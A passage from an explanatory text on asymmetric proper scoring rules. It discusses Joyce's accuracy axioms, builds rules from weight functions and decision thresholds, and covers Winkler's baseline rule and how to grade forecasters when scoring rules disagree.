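Joyce replied that the natural way to measure error depends on the task. Archery targets have circular rings, so a shot is scored by its distance from the centre. Adding the vertical and horizontal errors instead would rate an arrow nine inches low and two inches to the right above one six inches low and six inches to the right, although the second is closer to the bull's-eye. (Joyce's own version puts the second arrow six inches from the centre, which doesn't produce this effect.) His stronger reply is that the absolute-value rule lets contradictory credences score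 better than sensible ones whatever happens, as in the example with three propositions in the previous section. Maher's point about the gap in Joyce's original reasoning still stands, but the absolute-value rule is a poor reason to reject the axiom.

In 2009 Joyce offered a new defence. An urn contains nine white balls and one black ball, and someone has a credence of 0.1 that the ball drawn will be black. We see that it is black. Joyce asks whether we should advise her to take a pill that is equally likely to raise or lower that credence by 0.01. The pill increases her average penalty by 0.0001 under the Brier score, makes no difference to it under the absolute-value rule, and lowers it by about 0.0001 under the spherical rule. Joyce thinks many people will find it intolerable that random changes made without evidence could improve someone's beliefs on average.

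A defender of the spherical rule can answer that the person doesn't know the ball is black. She expects, by her own credences, to do worse if she takes the pill, as she would under any strictly proper rule. Joyce leaves the question open and treats convexity as optional.

Convexity allows unequal penalties but limits how unequal they can be. A curve is convex if its slope keeps rising, so for a proper rule (1 − b)w(b) must fall as b increases, and b × w(b) must rise. The polynomial rule from the section on Structure, with a weight function of 1 + b², meets both conditions. The cubic rule fails because b × w(b) starts to fall at 0.5, and the hybrid rule fails because (1 − b)w(b) is constant. Under the two conditions, errors around 0.9 can matter at most nine times as much as errors around 0.1, and at least a ninth as much.

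### Joyce's Symmetry axiom

The axiom that Joyce named Symmetry requires mirror-image compromises between two equally inaccurate sets of credences to be as inaccurate as each other. Otherwise, he argued, the most accurate compromise would be closer to one set than to the other, which would be an "unmotivated bias". This axiom doesn't compare overstatement with understatement either.

The logarithmic rule violates this axiom. Suppose three events happen. One forecaster gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another gave them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.45. Both forecasts have a total penalty of 1.820. A compromise that gives the first forecast a weight of three-quarters and the second a weight of one-quarter has a penalty of 1.722, but swapping the weights raises the penalty to 1.734.

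The first forecaster made one severe error, and the logarithmic penalty is steepest for severe errors, so the first steps away from 0.2 bring most of the improvement. Someone who thinks severe errors should count for more will accept this bias.

The axiom turns out to be very restrictive when combined with propriety. Consider a smooth rule that adds up penalties from one pair of curves, and suppose at least three events could all happen. Start from any credences mᵢ and move them by kᵢ in one direction, or by kᵢ in the opposite direction. If the two results are equally inaccurate, Symmetry requires them to stay equal when we shrink both moves by the same fraction. If f is the penalty curve for a truth, this is possible only if both of these sums are zero:

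Σ f′(mᵢ)kᵢ and Σ f‴(mᵢ)kᵢ³.

With three events, the moves for which the sum with f′ is zero form a plane. The sum with f‴ can be zero for all of them only if f‴ is zero, so the curve has to be quadratic. The same argument shows that the curve for a falsehood is also quadratic, and the slope test then leaves only the Brier score.

So Symmetry rules out every proper rule of this kind with unequal penalties, and also the logarithmic rule. Maher and the philosopher Allan Gibbard objected to Symmetry, and Gibbard rejected Normality too. In 2009 Joyce agreed that these objections "have merit" and looked for a theorem that didn't need either axiom.

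### Axioms that leave only the Brier score

Other authors have tried to show that the Brier score is the only acceptable rule, but each argument depends on at least one premise that a defender of unequal penalties can reject.

Leonard Savage's 1971 argument extends scoring from truth-values to probabilities, so that a credence of 0.6 can be scored for its accuracy as an estimate of a probability of 0.7. As Joyce presents it, a strictly proper, convex and additive measure of this kind must be a weighted sum of squared differences if it depends only on the distances between credences and probabilities. Savage also showed that the same result follows if the distance condition is replaced by the requirement that the score stay the same when the credences and probabilities are swapped. These two conditions closely resemble the two that made the weight function constant above, so anyone who wants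 w to vary will reject them, even if she accepts 0/1-symmetry.

Selten defended the exchange condition by imagining a case where one of two theories is right but nobody knows which. He argued that the error should be the same size whichever theory is wrong, because otherwise the rule would favour theories in some parts of the scale "without any justification". Joyce finds this convincing when only pure accuracy matters.

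Unequal penalties can be justified, however. Suppose a dam has a 0.011 chance of failing in any year and an engineer says 0.001. Her excess logarithmic penalty is 0.0164. If she says 0.011 when the chance is 0.001, it is 0.0077. The excess logarithmic penalty is also the average rate at which evidence builds up against a wrong probability, measured by the logarithm of how much better the true probability predicts each outcome. Observing many such dams would therefore expose the understatement about twice as fast as the overstatement. The penalties differ because the two errors fit the evidence differently, regardless of the cost of a flood. The Brier score gives both errors an excess penalty of 0.0001, the same as for saying 0.51 when the chance is 0.50.

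Leitgeb and Pettigrew's *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II* (2010) relies on a result from the first part of their work. They argue that people who try to minimise the expected inaccuracy of each credence separately and of all their credences together can face dilemmas unless the inaccuracy measure is quadratic. But one of their conditions already makes inaccuracy depend on Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that they give no reason to prefer this to the sum of the absolute differences. Substituting that sum and keeping their other conditions leaves the absolute-value rule as the only possible measure.

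Marcello D'Agostino and Corrado Sinigaglia, also in 2010, began with a penalty that depends on the difference between each credence and the truth, and used the same function to measure how far apart two people's credences are. Suppose two people agree about which of two propositions is more probable, and we swap the second person's credences in them. D'Agostino and Sinigaglia required the resulting increase in distance to depend only on the gap between each person's two credences. Squared differences satisfy this condition because the swap always adds twice the product of the two gaps. If one person has credences of 0.9 and 0.8 and the other has 0.6 and 0.4, the swap increases the sum of squares from 0.25 to 0.29. It adds the same 0.04 if the first person has 0.3 and 0.2 and the second has 0.3 and 0.1. Absolute differences fail the condition because their sum goes up by 0 in the first case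 and by 0.2 in the second, although the gaps are the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why the measure should use differences rather than ratios. With ratios, the conditions allow a measure that adds up −ln b for the true propositions and ignores the false ones. This measure is bad because someone who was certain of everything would get a perfect score, but it shows that the choice of differences needs its own argument.

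Richard Pettigrew added a symmetry condition for another reason. Aaron Bronfman had pointed out that the credences that beat an incoherent person's may differ from one reasonable measure of inaccuracy to another. *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the example of Phil, who has a credence of 0.9 in a proposition and 0.2 in its negation. Under the logarithmic rule, the coherent credences that beat his whether the proposition is true or false give it between 0.849 and 0.859. Under the spherical rule, they give it between 0.839 and 0.848. No credences beat Phil's under both rules, so if both are legitimate, it is hard to say what he should have believed instead. Pettigrew solves this by requiring the excess penalty to stay the same when the two sets of credences are swapped, which leaves only the Brier score as legitimate.

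Joyce rejects this step as unnecessary. He had already argued that Bronfman's objection fails if a single measure is correct in each context, even if we don't know which. The objection hardly arises for someone grading forecasts, because she chooses and announces a rule before anyone makes a forecast. Under the hybrid rule, for example, Phil can work out which credences would have beaten his. Pettigrew's argument doesn't give a weather service a reason to use Brier's rule, though it does give philosophers a reason to want one rule for everyone.

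### Believing truth and avoiding error

The usual reason for unequal penalties is practical (see the next section), but some philosophers have argued for them even when truth is the only concern.

William James held that we have two great duties as believers, to believe the truth and to avoid error, and that they conflict because a person who never commits herself avoids error but misses the truth. The mathematician W. K. Clifford put more weight on avoiding error, while James was more willing to risk it. Joyce connects their dispute with the convexity of the penalty curve. If the curve is convex, moving a credence away from the truth raises the penalty more than moving it the same distance towards the truth lowers it, which suits Clifford. A concave curve has the opposite effect, which suits James.

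This supports varying the weight function, but not breaking 0/1-symmetry. Someone who denies a proposition can be right or wrong just as easily as someone who asserts it. A follower of James and a follower of Clifford will disagree about how bold to be, but neither has a reason so far to treat a mistaken "yes" differently from a mistaken "no". The logarithmic and spherical rules can represent their disagreement. An argument from James to the hybrid rule also has to assume that, for the propositions being scored, one of these mistakes is worse than the other. For example, a scientist might think that wrongly announcing a new effect does more damage to later inquiry than overlooking one.

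Boris Babic developed a more general view in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk* (2019), in which the riskiness of a credence reflects a person's relative sensitivity to different kinds of error. His risk function is the expected inaccuracy turned upside down and rescaled, so a person's attitude to risk corresponds to a scoring rule, which need not be symmetric.

Such a rule also affects what she should believe before she has any evidence. Expected inaccuracy is highest, and risk lowest, at the credence b that gives her the same penalty whether or not the event happens (s(b,1) = s(b,0)). This credence is 0.5 for the Brier score, 0.423 for the cubic rule, and 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, for the hybrid rule. The hybrid rule's safest credence is above 0.5, even though the rule is hard on overstatement, because the distinctions that matter most under it are between high probabilities. Someone who says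 0.5 therefore gets a penalty of 0.5 if the event happens and only 0.193 if it doesn't.

This is a real drawback of using an asymmetric rule as a measure of accuracy. It seems strange that a cautious person who knows nothing about a proposition or its negation should lean towards whichever one the scorer happened to list. A grader can accept this more easily, since she can choose which side of the question to list for a reason.

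Pettigrew's book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022) instead leaves the measure of accuracy alone and puts the attitude to risk into the way people choose their first credences. In the simplest case, a person weighs her best possible outcome against her worst. If she uses the Brier score and gives the best outcome a weight of 0.7, then for credences of at least 0.5 she minimises

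0.7 × (1 − b)² + 0.3 × b²,

and chooses 0.7. By symmetry, 0.3 is just as good. If she gives the best outcome a weight of 0.5 or less, she chooses 0.5. So people who use the same symmetric rule can be bold or cautious, and a scorer who wants to respect both attitudes doesn't need unequal penalties to do it.

### What giving up Normality costs

Joyce's 1998 proof requires Normality. To find the nearest coherent credences without knowing what is true, the proof needs a measure of distance between two sets of credences that doesn't depend on the outcome. Joyce takes the differences between the two sets and uses the penalty that credences would receive if they differed from the truth by those amounts. Normality guarantees that this penalty is the same whichever propositions are true, although Joyce attributes this step to Structure.

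The theorem itself also fails without Normality. The tripled Brier score from the previous section, with s(b,1) = (1 − b)² and s(b,0) = 3b², satisfies the other five axioms, including Weak Convexity and Symmetry, because it is a weighted sum of squares for any given outcome. Someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain gets a penalty of 0.28 if it rains and 1.72 if it stays dry. A coherent forecaster needs a credence in rain above 0.735 to beat her if it rains and below 0.656 to beat her if it stays dry, so no coherent forecaster beats her in both cases. She even beats some coherent forecasters whatever happens, such as one with credences of 0.7 and 0.3, who gets 0.36 if it rains and 1.96 if it stays dry.

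The problem with this rule is that it is improper. The polynomial rule also breaks Normality, but it is strictly proper. It gives the same incoherent forecaster a penalty of 0.144 if it rains and 0.613 if it doesn't. A coherent forecaster who says 0.69 for rain and 0.31 for no rain gets lower penalties in both cases, 0.129 and 0.608.

Joyce's 2009 dominance theorem replaces Normality and Symmetry with Coherent Admissibility. The tripled rule violates Coherent Admissibility because it lets an incoherent forecaster beat a coherent one in both cases. Predd and colleagues' dominance theorem doesn't need Normality either. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, Pettigrew says the best existing arguments assume continuity, additivity and strict propriety, none of which is a symmetry condition. He then shows that the arguments don't need additivity.

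## Building a proper rule with unequal penalties

A scorer who gives up Normality can use unequal penalties, but she still has to choose them. Joyce's cubic and hybrid rules were examples in a philosophical argument, and there is no reason to expect either to suit a flood service. In the slope test, she writes down two curves and checks that they share a weight function. To build a rule for her own purpose, she can run the test backwards, choosing the weight function first and working out the curves from it.

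### From a weight function to a pair of penalties

In a proper rule, s(b,0) rises at the rate b × w(b) and s(b,1) falls at the rate (1 − b) × w(b). If perfect forecasts get a penalty of zero, the two curves must therefore be

s(b,0) = ∫ from 0 to b of t × w(t) dt

s(b,1) = ∫ from b to 1 of (1 − t) × w(t) dt.

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, give these formulas and trace the idea to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. They lead to a simple procedure:

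1. Decide where on the scale from 0 to 1 errors matter most.
2. Choose a function w that is larger there. It must never be negative, and it must not be zero across a whole interval.
3. Integrate to get the two curves.
4. Multiply both curves by the same positive number if the penalties are inconveniently large or small. (Multiplying only one would make the rule improper.)
5. Work out the expected penalty for a few honest and dishonest reports, to catch mistakes in the algebra.

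Suppose the scorer thinks that errors matter more the higher the probability. The simplest choice is w(t) = t, which gives

s(b,0) = ∫ from 0 to b of t² dt = b³/3

s(b,1) = ∫ from b to 1 of (t − t²) dt = 1/6 − b²/2 + b³/3.

The penalty is 1/3 for certainty in a falsehood and 1/6 for certainty against a truth, so the first is twice the second. Multiplying both curves by 6 gives 2b³ and 1 − 3b² + 2b³, with maximum penalties of 2 and 1. As a check, a forecaster with credence 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.357 if she reports 0.7, 0.457 if she reports 0.9 and 0.425 if she reports 0.5.

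A scorer may instead start with a ratio in mind, such as false alarms that cost three times as much as misses. The ratio of the two worst penalties is

∫ from 0 to 1 of t × w(t) dt ÷ ∫ from 0 to 1 of (1 − t) × w(t) dt = m/(1 − m),

where m is the average of t when each t counts in proportion to w(t). For w(t) = t this average is 2/3, which is why the ratio is 2. No straight-line weight function can go higher than that. A ratio of 3 needs an average of 3/4, and w(t) = t² has one. More generally, if w(t) is k(k + 1)t^(k−1), the curves are

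s(b,0) = k × b^(k+1) and s(b,1) = 1 − (k + 1)b^k + k × b^(k+1),

and the worst penalties are k and 1. With k = 1 this is the Brier score, and with k = 2 it is the rule above. With k = 3 it does what the scorer who tripled the Brier penalty was trying to do, except that a forecaster with credence 0.7 now reports 0.7 instead of 0.44. These are the power scores that Joyce listed as symmetric, with his z equal to k + 1. If missed events are the costly mistake, the scorer can replace b with 1 − b and exchange the two curves.

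The ratio of 3 applies only to forecasters who were certain. For milder mistakes the ratio is smaller. Under the same rule, the penalty is 1.97 for stating 0.9 when the event doesn't happen and 1.00 for stating 0.1 when it does. No proper rule can keep the ratio at k for every pair of opposite mistakes unless k is 1. If s(b,0) were always k times s(1 − b,1), comparing the slopes would show that w(b) = k × w(1 − b) for every b. Using this equation twice gives w(b) = k² × w(b), so k has to be 1.

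A proper rule can also be built by choosing one penalty curve and deriving the other. *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification* (Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger, 2015) makes the penalty for a truth fall in a straight line, written here as s(b,1) = 1 − b. The slope is −1, so w(b) must be 1/(1 − b), and integrating t/(1 − t) gives s(b,0) = −b − ln(1 − b). The result is the hybrid rule, whose penalty for certainty in a falsehood is infinite because the area under w is infinite near 1. To keep both penalties finite, the area under w must be finite at both ends of the scale.

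### Thresholds for action

The choice of w looks less arbitrary once we consider how people use forecasts.

Imagine a ski resort that can open a week early if it expects snow. If it opens and snow falls, it gains 1,000 euros. If it opens and no snow falls, it loses 9,000. If it stays shut, it neither gains nor loses. When the probability of snow is p, opening is worthwhile if

p × 1,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 9,000,

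that is, if p is above 0.9. In general, the threshold is the loss from a wrong action divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a right one.

The resort's decision already defines a scoring rule. If no snow comes, a forecast above 0.9 costs the resort 9,000 euros, and if snow comes, a forecast of 0.9 or less costs it the 1,000 euros it could have earned. This is right-or-wrong scoring with unequal penalties and a cut-off of 0.9 instead of 0.5, so it is proper but not strictly proper.

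The users of a public forecast have different thresholds. Suppose we measure each user's costs in units that make a wrong action cost t and a missed opportunity cost 1 − t, where t is the user's threshold. Let w(t) be the number of users with thresholds near t, weighted by how much each has at stake. (The resort's weight is 10,000 euros, the sum of its possible loss and gain.) When the forecast is b, everyone with a threshold below b acts. If the event doesn't happen, each of them loses t, and their total loss is the integral of t × w(t) from 0 to b. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above b has missed an opportunity worth 1 − t, and their total loss is the integral of (1 − t) × w(t) from b to 1.

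These are the two curves from the beginning of the section. A proper rule with a weight function w therefore adds up the losses of a population of users whose thresholds are distributed according to w. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the philosopher Ben Levinstein used this result, which is due to Schervish, to explain why accuracy is valuable. Averaging over decisions with a continuous spread of thresholds gives a continuous, strictly proper rule, and every such rule can be built this way. The thresholds have to cover the whole scale, because if no user has a threshold in some range, a forecaster whose probability lies in that range can report any other value in it without penalty.

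This also explains the excess penalty. If the true probability is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.95, the resort opens when it should have stayed shut, and its expected loss is 0.3 × 9,000 − 0.7 × 1,000 = 2,000 euros. If the true probability is 0.95 and the forecast is 0.7, it stays shut and misses an expected gain of 500 euros. Both forecasts are off by 0.25, but the first loss is larger because the true probability is further from the threshold. A user whose threshold isn't between the forecast and the true probability loses nothing.

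For the resort alone, the rule with k = 9 is a natural choice, because its worst penalties are 9 and 1, the same as the resort's losses in thousands of euros. Its curves are

s(b,0) = 9b¹⁰ and s(b,1) = 1 − 10b⁹ + 9b¹⁰.

Unlike the resort's own losses, this rule is strictly proper, but it barely penalises errors at the lower end of the scale. If the true probability is 0.2, reporting 0.4 instead adds only 0.0004 to the expected penalty, so a forecaster has almost no reason to take care over low probabilities. Adding a tenth of the Brier score to the rule raises this difference to 0.0044. The worst penalties rise only slightly, to 9.1 and 1.1, which is worth accepting to get useful forecasts below 0.5.

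The mirror image of this rule suits a river service that considers a missed flood nine times as bad as a false alarm. The penalty is 9(1 − b)¹⁰ if the flood comes and 1 − 10(1 − b)⁹ + 9(1 − b)¹⁰ if it doesn't. Unlike the Brier score with misses multiplied by nine, this rule is proper, so a forecaster who believes the chance of a flood is 10 per cent does best to announce 10 per cent. Residents can then decide whether that chance is high enough to move their furniture upstairs.

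A rule that penalizes missed floods heavily should make forecasters more careful about the low probabilities at which residents have to decide, without making them issue higher probabilities.

### Forecasts with several kinds of users

Elliott and colleagues use the example of a storm forecast for a coastal town. A fisherman who goes out in a storm may lose his boat, so he stays ashore if the probability of a storm is above 0.25. A restaurant owner wants a full staff when the town has visitors, so she cuts back only if the probability is above 0.75. A forecast of 0.5 keeps the fisherman ashore but doesn't change the restaurant's staffing. Choosing a scoring rule means deciding how much weight to give each group, perhaps based on how many fishermen and restaurant owners there are or how much revenue they bring in. The popular rules all give equal weight to thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, and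 Elliott and colleagues see no obvious reason why that should be right in general.

A scorer who doesn't know who the users are can use the Brier score, which counts every threshold equally, but a good average can hide a bad result for some users. Suppose storms come on 35 of 100 days. A forecaster says 0.8 on 50 days, of which 30 are stormy, and 0.1 on the other 50, of which 5 are stormy. Her average Brier penalty is 0.185, better than the 0.2275 of someone who says 0.35 every day.

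| Forecast | Brier score | Fisherman's total loss | Restaurant owner's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.1, depending on the day | 0.185 | 8.75 | 16.25 |
| 0.35 every day | 0.2275 | 16.25 | 8.75 |

The fisherman benefits from the better forecaster, but the restaurant owner would have lost about half as much with the constant forecast. She cut her staff on all fifty days when the forecast was 0.8, and there was no storm on twenty of them.

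Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues prove in *U-Calibration* (2023) that no procedure for optimising a single rule, such as Brier's, can rule out this kind of failure. They propose judging a series of forecasts by its worst result, relative to forecasting the overall frequency every day, under any proper rule with bounded penalties. Although there are infinitely many such rules, when the event has only two outcomes it is enough to examine those with a single threshold, because the worst of these gives the answer to within a factor of two. A scorer who doesn't know who will use the forecasts can therefore calculate the losses at a range of thresholds, as in the table, and look for any at which the forecasts do worse than a constant.

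Calibrated forecasts pass this test, but so do some uncalibrated ones. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that passing the test is easier to guarantee than calibration. Under their forecasting procedure, the expected worst-case shortfall over T days grows no faster than the square root of T, whatever the weather. No procedure can guarantee such slow growth for the calibration error they use.

### Beta-shaped weights

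Most scorers know roughly which thresholds matter but not exactly how the weight should vary. Buja and colleagues offer a family of weight functions with two adjustable numbers:

w(t) = t^(α−1) × (1 − t)^(β−1).

This has the shape of the beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Raising α moves weight towards 1, and raising β moves it towards 0. Several familiar rules belong to the family, apart from constant factors:

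| α | β | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | −1/2 | Boosting loss |
| 0 | 0 | Logarithmic |
| 1 | 1 | Brier |
| 1 | 0 | Hybrid |
| 1 | 2 | Cubic |
| 2 | 1 | The rule with w(t) = t |
| equal and very large | | Close to right-or-wrong scoring at 0.5 |

Boosting combines many simple classifiers into a better one. Buja and colleagues worked out which proper rule corresponds to its usual loss function. This rule puts even more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1 than the logarithmic rule does. They suspect that boosting succeeds in spite of this loss function.

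When α and β are both positive, the average threshold is α/(α + β), and the ratio of the worst penalties is α/β. For the ski resort, the average should be 0.9, so α should be nine times β. Their sum can still be chosen. With a sum of 1, the standard deviation of the thresholds is 0.21. With a sum of 10, which gives the rule with k = 9, it is 0.09, and with a sum of 100 it is 0.03. The ratio of the worst penalties is 9 to 1 in every case, but a higher sum makes the penalty more sensitive to changes in forecasts near 0.9 and less sensitive to changes elsewhere.

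Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule*, recommend that the scorer first set α/(α + β) from the relative costs of a false alarm and a miss, then choose α + β to reflect how sure she is about those costs. If she is unsure, she should keep α + β low so that the weight covers a wide range of thresholds. Buja and colleagues likewise note that people seldom know their costs precisely, which they take as a reason to average over a range of thresholds instead of optimising for one.

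A large sum has another disadvantage, which Merkle and Steyvers illustrate with α = 30 and β = 90. The average threshold is then 0.25, and the rule puts very little weight above 0.5, so a forecaster who always says 0.85 gets practically the same score as one who always says 0.5. Merkle and Steyvers call such a rule "practically non-strict" because, although in theory only honest reports get the best expected score, some other reports do almost as well. The rule with k = 9 has the same problem at the lower end, and mixing in a little of the Brier score again remedies it.

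The threshold with the greatest weight also differs from the average threshold. For the rule with k = 9, w(t) is 90t⁸, which is greatest at 1, so errors around 0.99 count for more than errors around the resort's threshold of 0.9. The scorer can put the peak at 0.9 by using α = 10 and β = 2, because the peak is at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2) when both parameters exceed 1. But the ratio of the worst penalties is then only 5. Buja and colleagues use the average for most purposes and the peak for some of their proofs. A scorer should match the average if they care mainly about total losses after bad mistakes, or the peak if they care mainly about getting a particular decision right.

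When α and β are positive whole numbers, the penalties are polynomials that can be worked out by hand. For other values, the free R package *scoring*, available on CRAN, computes and plots them. The plot is worth checking before announcing a rule, because a flat stretch in both curves is much easier to see there than in the formula.

### Winkler's rule and its baseline

Robert Winkler wanted an asymmetric rule for a different reason. In *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994), he observed that the rules in common use all give a well-calibrated forecaster her worst expected score when the probability is one-half, which makes forecasts from different places hard to compare. At a desert station where it rains on 10 per cent of days, a forecaster who says 0.1 every day has an average Brier penalty of 0.09. At a coastal station where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who correctly sorts the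 days into those with a 0.8 probability of rain and those with a 0.2 probability averages 0.16. The desert forecaster appears better, although she has only looked up the climate records.

Winkler's solution was to measure each forecast against a baseline probability c, such as the usual frequency of rain at that station. It works with any strictly proper rule. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020), in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, restate the version based on squared errors as a reward, and reversing the sign turns it into a penalty:

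s(b,1) = [(1 − b)² − (1 − c)²]/T

s(b,0) = [b² − c²]/T,

where T is (1 − c)² if b is above c, and c² otherwise. The first step is to subtract the penalty that the baseline forecast would have received. The second is to divide by T, which sets the score for being certain and right to −1, whichever outcome occurs. A forecaster who reports the baseline always gets 0, so a negative average means that she has done better than the climate records.

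If her credence is p and she reports it, her expected penalty is −(p − c)²/T. Its worst value is zero, which occurs only when p equals the baseline c and she knows nothing beyond the records. In the example, the desert forecaster averages 0 and the coastal forecaster averages −(0.3/0.5)² = −0.36, so the rule ranks them correctly. Winkler applied a quadratic rule of this kind to a large set of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service, where differences in climate are an obvious complication.

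The divisor T depends on the forecast, which is normally a way to make a rule improper. It is safe here because the subtraction comes first. With credence p, the expected penalty for reporting b is

[(b − p)² − (c − p)²]/T.

If a forecaster's probability p is below the baseline, any report above the baseline is further from p than the baseline is, so its expected penalty is positive whatever T is. She therefore can't gain by crossing the baseline, and T is constant on her own side of it. The same argument applies when p is above the baseline. The scorer must fix the baseline before the outcomes are known, as with any other weight.

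Subtracting the baseline's penalty moves the worst expected score from 0.5 to c but leaves every forecaster's incentives as they were under the Brier score, because it only adds a constant to each curve. The division, however, changes the weight function to 2/c² below the baseline and 2/(1 − c)² above it. With a baseline of 0.2, these weights are 50 and 3.125, so errors below the baseline count sixteen times as much as errors above it.

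As a result, rare events have very unequal penalties. With a baseline of 0.2, a forecaster who is certain of rain gets a penalty of 1.5 if it stays dry, while one who is certain of dry weather gets 9 if it rains. With a baseline of 0.01, the second penalty rises to 199. This may be appropriate for measuring skill, since it takes knowledge to say correctly that a rare event is even less likely than usual today. But the climate determines the ratio, regardless of what people lose in a flood. A scorer who cares about those losses should derive w from the users' thresholds.

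Merkle and Steyvers describe two later families of rules that also have a baseline. In one family, the squared-error rule has the same denominator for both outcomes and on both sides of the baseline. This rule is the Brier score multiplied by a constant, with other constants added, so changing its baseline does not affect incentives. A rule can therefore have a baseline in its formula without penalizing errors on one side of the scale more than on the other.

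Iacopini and colleagues extend Winkler's rule from yes-or-no events to quantities such as employment or the price of oil. For every number u, they score the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most u, then integrate the scores over all u. The ranked probability score is built the same way from Brier's rule. They prove that the resulting rule is strictly proper for any c between 0 and 1. When c is close to 1, the rule penalizes forecasts especially heavily for putting too much probability on low values. A central bank that would rather be too pessimistic about employment than too optimistic would therefore choose a c close to 0.

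### When unequal penalties change what forecasters report

A forecaster with credence 0.7 who is free to report 0.7 will do so under all of these rules, because they are strictly proper. The differences between the rules affect her report only if something stops her from reporting 0.7. If her employer has just two grades of warning, "possible" (counted as 0.5) and "likely" (counted as 0.9), she chooses the one with the smaller excess penalty.

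| Rule | Excess penalty for 0.9 | Excess penalty for 0.5 | Her choice | Says 0.9 if her credence is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 | either | 0.700 |
| Logarithmic | 0.154 | 0.082 | 0.5 | 0.732 |
| Hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | 0.5 | 0.751 |
| Cubic | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.9 | 0.656 |
| w(t) = 6t | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.5 | 0.719 |
| k = 9 | 0.454 | 0.023 | 0.5 | 0.812 |
| Winkler, baseline 0.2 | 0.063 | 0.063 | either | 0.700 |

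With the same credence and evidence, she picks "possible" under the hybrid rule and "likely" under the cubic rule. The last column gives the credence at which she would switch. It equals the average of the thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9, weighted by w, because her choice between the two grades matters only to users with thresholds in that range. Under the rule with k = 9, a credence of 0.8 isn't enough for her to pick "likely".

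Winkler's rule shows that the worst penalties are a poor guide to such choices. With a baseline of 0.2, the penalty for one kind of certain mistake is six times the penalty for the other, but the weight function w is constant above 0.2, so the forecaster is as indifferent there as under the Brier score. To predict how an asymmetric rule will affect behaviour, a scorer needs to look at w over the range of forecasts people are likely to make.

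An employer can remove the effect by letting forecasters state any probability, but unequal penalties will still influence where they spend their time. Suppose a forecaster can investigate one of two events before reporting. Her credence is 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and either investigation is equally likely to raise or lower her credence by 0.1. Under the Brier score, she expects either investigation to lower her penalty by 0.01. Under the rule with w(t) = 6t, she expects investigating the first to lower it by 0.027 and investigating the second to lower it by only 0.003. If users care most about high probabilities, she should investigate the first event, so unequal penalties can be useful even when everyone is able to report honestly.

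Like the forecaster with two grades of warning, a statistical model often can't express the true probabilities, because a simple formula can't produce every pattern. If the model can represent them, fitting it with any strictly proper rule will recover them given enough data, and the logarithmic rule uses the data most efficiently. If it can't, the choice of rule determines where the model will be wrong.

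Elliott and colleagues demonstrate this with simulations. In one of them, the true probability depends on a quantity x, which ranges from −2.5 to 2.5, through a formula that contains x². The model has no such term, so it can't fit the truth, and it has only one number to adjust. They fitted the model to a million simulated cases under several rules. These are the probabilities that result from three of the fits:

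| | True probability | Logarithmic rule | Hybrid rule | Mirror image of hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −2 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| x = 2 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The hybrid rule gives the best fit at x = −2, where the probability is high, and the worst at x = 2. Its mirror image does the opposite. Although the hybrid rule penalizes overstatement heavily, it led to a higher probability at x = −2 than the logarithmic rule. All three models understate the probability there, and the hybrid rule corrects more of this error than the logarithmic rule does because it gives more weight to errors near the top of the scale.

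The differences are large enough to affect decisions. A user who acts when the probability is above 0.7 would act in 27 per cent of cases if she knew the true probabilities. She acts in 24 per cent of cases if she relies on the model fitted with the hybrid rule, in 11 per cent with the logarithmic rule, and never with the mirror-image rule. The order is reversed for a user with a threshold of 0.3, who should always act because the true probability is always above 0.3. She always acts with the mirror-image rule, but wrongly holds back in 11 per cent of cases with the logarithmic rule and in 24 per cent with the hybrid rule.

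## Grading and ranking forecasters when penalties are unequal

None of the models that Elliott and colleagues fitted was right, and the best one depended on the user's threshold. Graders face the same problem, because real forecasters all miss the true probabilities in different ways and two proper scoring rules can disagree about who did better.

### When two proper rules disagree

Suppose Ann and Ben forecast rain for the same 100 days. The chance of rain is 0.7 every day, and it rains on 70 of them. Ann always says 0.85 and Ben always says 0.5. These are their average penalties:

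| Rule | Ann | Ben | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.233 | 0.250 | Ann |
| Logarithmic | 0.683 | 0.693 | Ann |
| Cubic | 0.143 | 0.163 | Ann |
| Hybrid | 0.419 | 0.408 | Ben |

The users' decisions explain the reversal. A user with a threshold of 0.6 should act, but she won't if she follows Ben, and she loses an average of 0.1 a day as a result. A user with a threshold of 0.8 should not act, and she loses the same amount by following Ann. Ann gives better advice for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, Ben for those between 0.7 and 0.85, and their advice is the same for all others. Ben wins under the hybrid rule because it puts enough weight on the upper range.

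A grader can therefore check whether the choice of rule matters before she makes it, by plotting each forecaster's average loss against the threshold. If Ann's curve is never above Ben's, no proper rule can rank Ben first. If the curves cross, some strictly proper rules favour Ann and others favour Ben.

Luck can affect the ranking as much as the choice of scoring rule, and a hundred forecasts are too few to rank these two people reliably. If it had rained on 69 days instead of 70, Ben would have won under the logarithmic rule, and with 67 wet days he would have won under the Brier score too.

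A published grade should name the rule, say which side of each question the grader scored and whether she clipped the forecasts, and give a margin of error. It should also include the score under a second rule with a different weight function, and the score of someone who reported the overall frequency every time. In the example, that person would have had a hybrid penalty of 0.361 and a Brier penalty of 0.210, better than both Ann and Ben under either rule. For most purposes, the fact that this person beat them both is more important than whether Ann or Ben came first. If the grader also publishes the forecasts, readers can apply whatever rule suits their decisions.

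### Forecasts that are too wide or too narrow

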